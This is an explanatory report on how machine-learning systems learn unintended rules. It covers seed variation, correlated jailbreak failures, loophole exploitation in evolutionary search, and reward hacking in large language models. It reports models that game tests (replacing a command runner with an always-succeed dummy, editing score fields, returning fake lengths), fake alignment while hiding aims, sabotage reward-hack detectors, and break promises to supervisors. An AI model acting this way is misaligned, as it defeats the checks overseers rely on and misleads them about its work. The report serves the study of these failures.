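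Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. At first, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days an infection lasts. Early case counts reveal the difference between β and 1/*D*, but neither value separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both fit the data perfectly. Under the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. The forecast that gradient descent produces depends on where it starts.

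D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in deep networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but their scores varied much more on artificially corrupted versions of the images. Ten networks that graded photographs of the retina did about equally well on images from familiar types of camera, but their performance diverged on images from a type missing from their training data. How much language models relied on gender in their predictions also varied with the seed.

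A more recent experiment found a much larger gap. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, took an existing speech recogniser with about two billion weights and trained it further on 460 hours of clear recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Each of the six runs used a different seed but started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and the dropout.

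The six versions' word error rates, roughly the share of words that the system gets wrong, were within 0.04 points of one another on held-out LibriSpeech recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they were up to 8.57 points apart. The version with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer relying on the usual held-out test would have chosen the worst version for the Common Voice speakers.

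The seed also affected how accurate the system was for particular groups. For Black speakers in another dataset, the error rates of the six versions spanned 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide, because it reflects only the choice of test recordings. Testing one version on more recordings doesn't reduce the variation between versions. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the variation in that ratio between seeds hardly changed.

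Turning off dropout left 78% of the variation between training runs on the study's main measure of fairness, which suggests that the order of the recordings mattered more. The researchers didn't control the order in which the computer added numbers, so that may have contributed too. Training on 960 hours of recordings instead of 460, including more varied and difficult ones, reduced the variation considerably. The seed had a bigger effect than a deliberate change in how much the system compresses audio on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours, but on only 6 with 960.

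The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because increasing the clear recordings from 100 to 460 hours made the variation 1.37 times larger. The variety of the data may matter more, as it did for the coin agent, but a direct comparison of variety with quantity was inconclusive. The study covers only English and one family of models. Three seeds of a version with eight billion weights showed the same pattern, differing by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

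Variation between seeds also weakens claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it to the usual calculation for medical imaging:

total error² = test-sampling error² + δ<sub>A</sub>² + δ<sub>B</sub>²

Here δ<sub>A</sub> and δ<sub>B</sub> are the standard deviations between seeds for methods A and B. If both are one percentage point, a typical value in the studies examined, the total error cannot fall below 1.4 points, however many scans the test includes. If a single network from method A then beats a single network from method B by one point, there is about a 24% chance that B is the better method, even with an unlimited test set. Those studies used only a few hundred scans each, so the variation may be smaller in larger projects.

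### One hundred and fifty language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they test the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around this training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with the same training fail on the same jailbreaks.

A language model usually learns in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a huge collection, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Chang and colleagues used 25 data recipes, each a different choice of pretraining text and filtering. For each recipe, they took three models that differed only in their pretraining seed and gave each one the same post-training twice, with different seeds. This produced 150 models (25 × 3 × 2), each with about a billion parameters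 (weights).

They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts, and used another model to judge which answers were refusals. This gave each model a list of 3,212 failure rates. They then calculated the correlation between any two models' lists, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models have the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the prompts.

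| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

Switching to a different run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Switching to different data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order for all 25 recipes.

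Even the correlations in the last row are fairly high, partly because some prompts are harder than others for every model. But the differences between rows matter in practice. When one model failed on a prompt at least nine times out of ten, so did the other copy from that pretraining run in 75.0% of cases, a model from another run on the same data in 60.9%, and a model trained on different data in 58.7%. Failure rates were also distinctive enough that, given one copy from each of the 75 pretraining runs, the researchers could use them alone to match every copy to its partner.

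The data had more influence on how often a model failed. The recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise. Even so, comparing two recipes using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models for each recipe.

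Reusing the seed made models' patterns of failures only slightly more alike in an experiment by Chang and colleagues. They repeated one of the pretraining runs twice from its own seed, with the same data in the same order and bit-identical starting weights. After post-training, the failure patterns of models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe. The two repeats, which used the same hardware and software, had a correlation of 0.851 with each other. Small differences in the GPUs' arithmetic had therefore changed the pattern of failures almost as much as a new seed would, as one would expect if early training is as sensitive as Kwok and colleagues found.

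Other reruns shared only the initial weights or only the data order with an earlier run. Both kinds of pair had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. So a developer could not have kept the failures the same by holding just one of these random choices constant.

The study tested only small models from one family of pretraining runs, with one style of post-training. None had more than about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. The pattern also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with a second set of safety data. The automatic judge missed many refusals, which made the models look less safe than they were, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, they still found closer agreement between copies of one run. The study does not establish how large the effect is in a much bigger model, and finding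 out would be expensive because it takes several complete pretraining runs on the same data.

### Repeatable training can still teach the wrong rule

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed all of this variation when they trained a language model called Open-1B. Their software does every addition in a fixed order on every kind of chip. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result is the same on any chip. The order of the training text is also the same however many machines take part. Anyone can now repeat a step of the training on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published one to the last bit. Training this way cost about five times as much as optimised training.

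These checks can reveal whether someone secretly added data, for example to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They don't improve the model's behaviour, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing the process does not remove the model's biases. If Pomerleau had been able to repeat his training exactly, every run would have produced the same network, which steered by the grass.

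A network can learn an unintended rule without any randomness in training, as the two-weight model did. A new seed would not have helped the coin agents either, since they ran to the right with several different seeds. When several rules fit the data, fixing the random choices selects one of them, and it may well be the wrong one. Training several networks and comparing them on unusual inputs can at least expose the problem, since disagreement means that the data did not determine which rule to learn. But agreement is weak evidence that they learned the right rule, as the coin agents show.

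Randomness in training also means that a check on one trained network does not automatically apply to the next. A developer can safely copy a tested network's weights, because the copy contains the same rules, but training again with the same code and data produces a different network. Its average accuracy on familiar data will probably be much the same, as Jordan found, but the earlier list of specific failures may no longer apply. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own search for harmful failures.

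The correlation of 0.984 suggests that keeping the pretrained model and repeating only the later training is less risky, but it isn't always safe. The six speech recognisers also started from identical weights, and their results on Common Voice differed by up to 8.57 points.

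## Why do genetic algorithms exploit whatever the fitness test leaves open?

A genetic algorithm relies on chance even more than gradient descent does, because every change it makes to a candidate is random. A change can raise the score by improving performance on the task or by exploiting something the fitness test doesn't check. Selection keeps both kinds of change because it uses only the score.

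### One generation, step by step

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, gives the numbers for a complete search. Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted an electronic circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with an output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip computed and how it connected to its neighbours. The search began with 50 random strings, and each generation had four steps:

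1. Scoring. The computer loaded each string onto the chip and played the circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was essentially the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
2. Selection. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, a practice known as elitism. The program chose parents for the other 49 by rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one.
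3. Crossover. The program recombined two parents, at a single random cut, with a probability of 0.7.
4. Mutation. Each bit of the offspring had a 0.15% chance of flipping, which is about 2.7 flips per string.

Each circuit took five seconds to test, so a generation took about four minutes, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson had to correct the score before any of this worked. A circuit that passes the tone straight through is useless and should score zero. Small effects in the measuring equipment gave it a slightly higher score, and the search got stuck on it. The correction factors for the two tones differ by less than 1%. An earlier score that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold also failed, because it gave no credit for small improvements.

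### How quickly selection spreads a loophole

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate when a candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, which is a common alternative to ranking. If a fraction *p* of the population has *w* times the fitness of the rest, its expected share of the next generation is

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Each generation therefore multiplies the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *w*. Suppose that 1% of the population has found a loophole that doubles its fitness. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double each time:

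| Generation | Odds | Share with the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 : 99 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 : 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 : 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 : 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 99 | 91% |

Even a 10% advantage would produce a majority after 49 generations. Nothing in the formula depends on why the fitness is higher.

The calculation leaves out chance, crossover and mutation. In a population of 100, a single candidate with the loophole has about a 14% chance of leaving no offspring, though elitism would save it if it had the top score. Crossover and mutation also break some of the copies. But a loophole that disappears can reappear, and this is more likely if many different strings produce it.

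*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by small corrections, but many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. The standard design needs a delicate balance between its settings, while a very large range of settings produces spinning. Spinning was a good solution, and it coped better with differences between individual robots. But a loophole is also easier to find than the intended solution when many more settings produce it.

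A trait can even spread without raising the score. Programs evolved by genetic algorithms tend to fill up with code that does nothing, and Lehman and colleagues explain that this protects them from mutation. If all ten of a program's instructions matter, a random change to one instruction always hits something important. If the program also has ninety useless instructions, a random change hits something important only a tenth of the time. The longer program performs no better, but more of its offspring still work. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to zero for much the same reason, and improvement stopped.

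### Why a score is enough

Thompson's final circuit separated the two tones perfectly, which many people had thought impossible. It had no clock, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time. To find the necessary cells, Thompson wrote a program that held the output of one cell after another constant and kept the change if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held their outputs constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

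Gradient descent would have had difficulty finding this circuit, because it computes its slopes from a formula for how the settings affect the output. The usual formula treats the cells as logic gates and ignores stray coupling between them, so its slopes could not lead to a design that relies on coupling. Thompson points out that a complete description would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit. His genetic algorithm needed no equations, because it tried each circuit on the real chip and measured what happened. Reinforcement learning can also find such quirks, because it can learn from scores without a formula for its surroundings.

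Thompson scored the circuit on only one corner of one chip, at laboratory temperatures. When he moved the final population to a different corner, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, although another member of the population was almost perfect there. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when he cooled the chip to 23.5°C or heated it to 43°C. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, but acknowledged that nobody could test every combination of conditions.

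Thompson's circuit did its task, but some circuits in a later experiment scored well without doing theirs. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal by itself, from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave evolution almost nothing to select. He therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

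Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But when Layzell examined some of the other high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, he saw weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves stayed stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Rewarding strong output had let the search get started, but it also led the algorithm to keep circuits that worked as radio receivers.

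Even the real oscillators sometimes depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, since a simulation includes only the influences that its programmer thought relevant. When they simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the circuits didn't oscillate.

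### Loopholes in software

Simulations also have loopholes. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from evolutionary experiments, chosen as the best of 90 submissions. This selection can't show how often such surprises happen, but Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind is probably a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they scored. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone in the field has seen evolution maximise a sensible fitness function in an unwanted way.

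One example is GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. One experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that the programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and with nothing to compare outputs to, the test gave full marks to that program and all its competitors. In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a number-sorting program. It produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

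In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. His simulation rewarded a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he traced the problem to the simulator. The evolved software braked with a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, like a mileage counter passing its highest reading. The simulator then recorded no force and therefore no stress.

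Closing one loophole can also lead to another. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. He had used the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He changed the inputs to match normal conditions. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and programs then evolved to do these tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates during normal running and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

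In the GenProg and Feldt cases, the scores looked like success, and the researchers investigated because the results were too good or came too soon. A loophole that gave a slow, modest improvement would have been much harder to notice, and the collection can't include loopholes that nobody found.

### When a language model writes the mutations

Random changes to a long program usually break it, so newer systems use a language model to write the changes. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual loop. The system picks a parent program with a good score and puts its code and a description of the problem into a prompt. The language model writes a modification, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the result goes into a database of possible parents. The loop repeats hundreds or thousands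 of times. Many systems keep several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copy the best programs between them, so that one early success doesn't take over every population.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works this way and has produced new results in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and published several papers based on them. The study, by AlphaEvolve's own developers, calls reward hacking (getting a high score by a route that defeats its purpose) "a frequent failure pattern", though it doesn't count the cases. One user reported a program that created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. This didn't require editing the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve can't do. In Python, the language of these programs, code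 can define a list-like object that reports any length the code specifies, and an evaluator that checks the length will receive that number.

Like Layzell, the mathematicians found that the search had nothing to guide it when only a complete solution earned a better score. A user and the AlphaEvolve team therefore discussed giving partial credit, but the user objected that, for this kind of problem, a construction that is 99% right may be very different from one that is fully right.

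A language model can introduce a loophole through an ordinary programming mistake. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that save memory in language models. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of a long prompt in a cache. The programs selected which tokens to drop from the cache, and were scored on how well the model still answered questions about the text.

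Two runs produced programs that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded, so the researchers became suspicious and found that the programs were keeping every token. The original code reordered the whole list of tokens so that the best ones came last, then kept only that last part. The language model had dropped the second step. For example, a program that should have kept the best two tokens out of ten would have returned all ten, with the best two at the end. The evaluator never checked how many tokens came back. After the researchers restored the step, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

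### What the remedies catch

A developer can look for loopholes before the search begins. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a second language model that reads the planned experiment and warns about known kinds of reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues found these warnings useful for common hacks, but new ones still often appeared during the search. Users learned to run short trial experiments, inspect the results and tighten the evaluator before starting a run that might last for days.

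Testing on held-out data didn't help in the cache experiment. Programs that passed a small initial test took a second test with different questions, and this second test provided three-quarters of the final score. But a program that discards nothing does well on any set of questions. Held-out data can expose a program that has only adapted to particular examples, whereas this loophole was in the scoring rule, which was the same for both tests.

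In a later run, Poudel and colleagues tried to restrict the edits by placing the token-selection code outside the section marked as editable. This failed because the markers were only comments in the code. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them, and the software accepted changes outside them. At round 1,264, the language model removed the same instruction from the token-selection code. The resulting program scored 95.6, overtaking a genuine solution from round 1,073 that had scored 90.7, and the search did not keep the genuine solution.

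The researchers then made the evaluator check the number of tokens at every stage and reject any violation as invalid, whatever its score. This closed the loophole that caused both failures. They could write the check because scores suspiciously close to those of an uncompressed cache had led them to the failures.

Another approach is to inspect every candidate after scoring it. Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper, in which a second AI agent reads each new program and excludes it from the pool of parents if it exploits the evaluator. The test task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The best human solution scores 2.634. Without the second agent, the stronger of two language models produced programs with scores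 above 10<sup>10</sup>.

The second agent flagged an average of 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one version of the system and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's. Although the weaker model wrote only about 100 programs per run, about eight of them would have been hacks at a rate of 7.8%. The weaker model also produced no impossible scores when the second agent was switched off. This suggests that more capable models produce more hacks, but the evidence comes from two models, one task and two runs of each version.

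It is less clear whether the inspection improved the search. In one comparison using the stronger model, after the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the inspection. In the other, the best score was slightly lower with the inspection. For the weaker model, the inspection used computation that could have gone into writing more programs, and the best scores were lower. Discarding impossible scores is easy in this task because the limit is known, but it would not catch a hack that produced a plausible score such as 2.64. The paper doesn't report how many hacks the second agent missed.

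Some evolutionary systems breed only from correct programs. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems on ten problems in computer performance. One of them, ShinkaEvolve, has this rule, and another, OpenEvolve, does not. Both found good solutions, and OpenEvolve produced a method for spreading work across chips that ran 13 times faster than the best known one. Cheng and colleagues chose problems of this kind partly because correctness is easy to check. For instance, a test can confirm that a program that distributes tasks assigns every task it receives. They conclude that the solutions "are only as strong as their evaluators". A rule that admits only correct programs has the same limit, because it relies on the evaluator to decide which programs are correct.

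Some requirements are much harder to write down than the length of a list. Lehman uses the example of an office robot that reaches its destination but knocks over a vase on the way. A fitness function could penalize broken vases, but he considers anticipating every such harm tedious at best and often unrealistic. Researchers usually evolve robots in simple simulated rooms that contain little besides walls and the objects needed for the task, so a robot can get a perfect score without ever encountering a vase.

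## Which unintended lessons have been found in large language models?

Developers train large language models in several stages and score them on something different in each. Every stage updates the same weights, so what a model learns from programming tasks can also change how it answers a bored user who wants something to do.

### What each stage can teach

To predict text well in pretraining, a model has to imitate all kinds of writers, so it learns common misconceptions, insults and the speech of fictional villains. Learning these lowers the loss on pages where they occur, although nobody wants them from an assistant.

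In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a much smaller set of example conversations. They want the model to copy the answers, but it may also learn what they suggest about the kind of person who would give them. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that researchers trained to call birds by their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then began to behave like someone from the nineteenth century on other subjects, and asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home.

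In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or, for mathematics and programming, a program that checks the result. As in a genetic algorithm, the update does not depend on how an answer earned its score. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small games, each with a loophole that language models often learned to exploit without being told to. Some claimed that wrong answers were correct, and others changed a score field that they had access to. Their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or rose, so those scores did not reveal the problem.

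### A narrow lesson that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about subjects other than programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The answers included a suggestion that a bored user try taking expired medicines, and ideas for making money that involved theft and violence.

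In one control experiment, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had said it was for a computer security class. Models trained on these exchanges did not become broadly misaligned. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what the exchange implied about the assistant. A common explanation is that fine-tuning can make insecure code more likely either by teaching the model a specific habit of writing it or by making the model more like the malicious characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. Either change would fit the training data, just as shape and colour both did in the two-weight model.

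In this experiment, someone had to write or collect the bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether reinforcement learning could have the same effect by itself. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, for example by training it on documents that described them. One way to cheat was to end the test program early with the code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's real training runs and were known to be vulnerable to these methods.

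The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Learning to cheat led to much less of this other misbehaviour if the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. As in the result with the security class, models learned a different lesson from the same behaviour when it had an innocent explanation.

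### Does reward hacking always spread?

Later attempts with openly available models found less misalignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with four models of between 7 and 120 billion weights (Black and colleagues, 2026). *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarises the results. All the training produced reward hacking, but broader misalignment appeared in only some models and runs, mainly in two tests, one on disrupting a monitor and the other on framing a colleague. Even where the effect was strongest, misalignment scores were only about 4–12%, and they varied a lot between random seeds.

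Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Unlike the two earlier teams, they did not teach the models about the loopholes first. They also tried to prevent any single trick from working everywhere. In one environment, each test was a command that had to finish with exit code zero, and the tests had nothing else in common. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always returned zero. It often wrote "let's cheat" before doing something like this, but Kimi never announced its cheating.

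Both models went on to hack in unfamiliar environments, including a test in which a model can cheat against a chess program. But when Yudelson and Ivanov ran the six tests of misconduct from the Anthropic study, the scores were close to zero, except that Kimi occasionally failed the test about disrupting a monitor, as it had before the training. There was also essentially no misconduct in response to the questions from *Emergent Misalignment*.

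They then tried to cause the broader effect on purpose. Partway through training, they added an instruction that reward hacking was unsafe and completely unacceptable, reasoning that a model that learned to disobey it might become disobedient in general. The rate of hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models' other behaviour hardly changed.

The choice of models is probably not the main reason for the difference, because both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples. The difference may instead arise because documents about reward hacking lead a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. It may also depend on how many tricks a model needs, if a model that needs only one or two learns to cheat in general and one that needs many learns only those specific tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov find it unlikely that their tasks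 were more varied than Anthropic's, which counts against this second explanation. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or badly tuned. Nobody has run an experiment that changes one factor at a time, which would decide between these explanations.

Fine-tuning on insecure code is therefore much better established as a cause of broader misbehaviour than reward hacking is. Reward hacking can lead to sabotage, but whether it does seems to depend on training details that researchers have not yet identified.

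### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader of the training data could have found the insecure code or the loopholes in the experiments above. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where reading the data would not help. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

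Harmful traits passed through numbers in the same way. The researchers generated numbers with a teacher misaligned by training on insecure code, then removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect depends on the starting weights. It mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, but it occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

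Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose that the teacher and the student start from identical weights, and that training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *g* be the list of slopes that gives how one of the network's outputs changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *g* · Δ, which means multiplying each slope by the matching weight change and adding up the results. To imitate the teacher, the student moves its weights by a small multiple of (*g* · Δ) × *g*. The amount of this movement that goes in the teacher's direction is proportional to

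(*g* · Δ) × (*g* · Δ) = (*g* · Δ)²

Whatever the input is about, imitation moves the student's weights towards the change that gave the teacher its trait or at right angles to it, but never against it, because the dot product of the two models' weight changes is a square and so can't be negative.

The shape-and-colour model gives a simple example. Suppose the teacher and student copies both start at (1, 0), the intended rule, and further training moves the teacher to (1, 1), so that colour counts as well. The student then learns to imitate the teacher on objects with shape 1 and colour 1, for which the teacher outputs 2. This moves the student to (1.5, 0.5), giving it half of the teacher's reliance on colour. It now outputs 0.5 instead of 0 for an object with shape 0 and colour 1, although it never trained on such an object.

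If a large student network starts from different random weights than its teacher, a given weight plays a different role in each. The student's slopes differ from the teacher's, so the two factors in the formula no longer match and their product can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave it a few extra outputs with no meaning and trained a student to imitate only those outputs on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to recognise more than half of the digits, but one with different starting weights barely improved. The theorem covers only one small training step, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

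Developers often train a new model on text from an older one, and the two may well share a pretrained base. Removing objectionable text from that data cannot guarantee that the new model is free of the older one's traits. Using an older model with a different base should prevent traits from passing through the filtered text, but the new model can still learn an exploit from examples that openly contain it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits passed from a capable teacher model to other models through fine-tuning, though in several cases they lasted longer in models that had learned them by reinforcement learning.

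### Learning to please the grader

A model that hacks its training tasks might learn to do whatever earns a good grade, a lesson broader than a set of tricks but narrower than malice. Astral Codex Ten describes work from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find. It hacked and cheated on benchmark-style tasks, but behaved no worse than the regular model on tasks without any hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it to expect a grade and making a grader clearly visible.

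*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure reward-seeking, the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the conflict and answers 4.

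Conflicts like this are rare in training, where the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one then behave identically, just as an agent that seeks the coin behaves like one that runs right when the coin is always at the right. Researchers could state in the prompt that the grader rewards something else, but a capable model may suspect a test. In some transcripts, a model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

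Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned it on invented news articles, memos and textbooks, about 4,600 for each belief. For example, some documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while others described users who prefer loops. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might then have imitated that behaviour.

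Højmark and colleagues call the resulting difference in behaviour the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

If the two copies use comprehensions 90% and 30% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that sides with users.

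The documents include a second party because, in early experiments, they described only one party's preference, and a model could infer that everyone else shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, because it reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law.

#### Results from one training run

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Besides comprehensions, the documents covered two other harmless coding style choices. The sources set against the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

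Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew against all three other parties during training. Gaps between two parties other than the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed their preferences.

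| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to 87% before it trained on the documents, so the 87% afterwards does not mean that the documents taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A low rate of broken promises might therefore depend on the model continuing to believe that honesty earns a good grade. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify official reports.

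#### Does the gap measure what it should?

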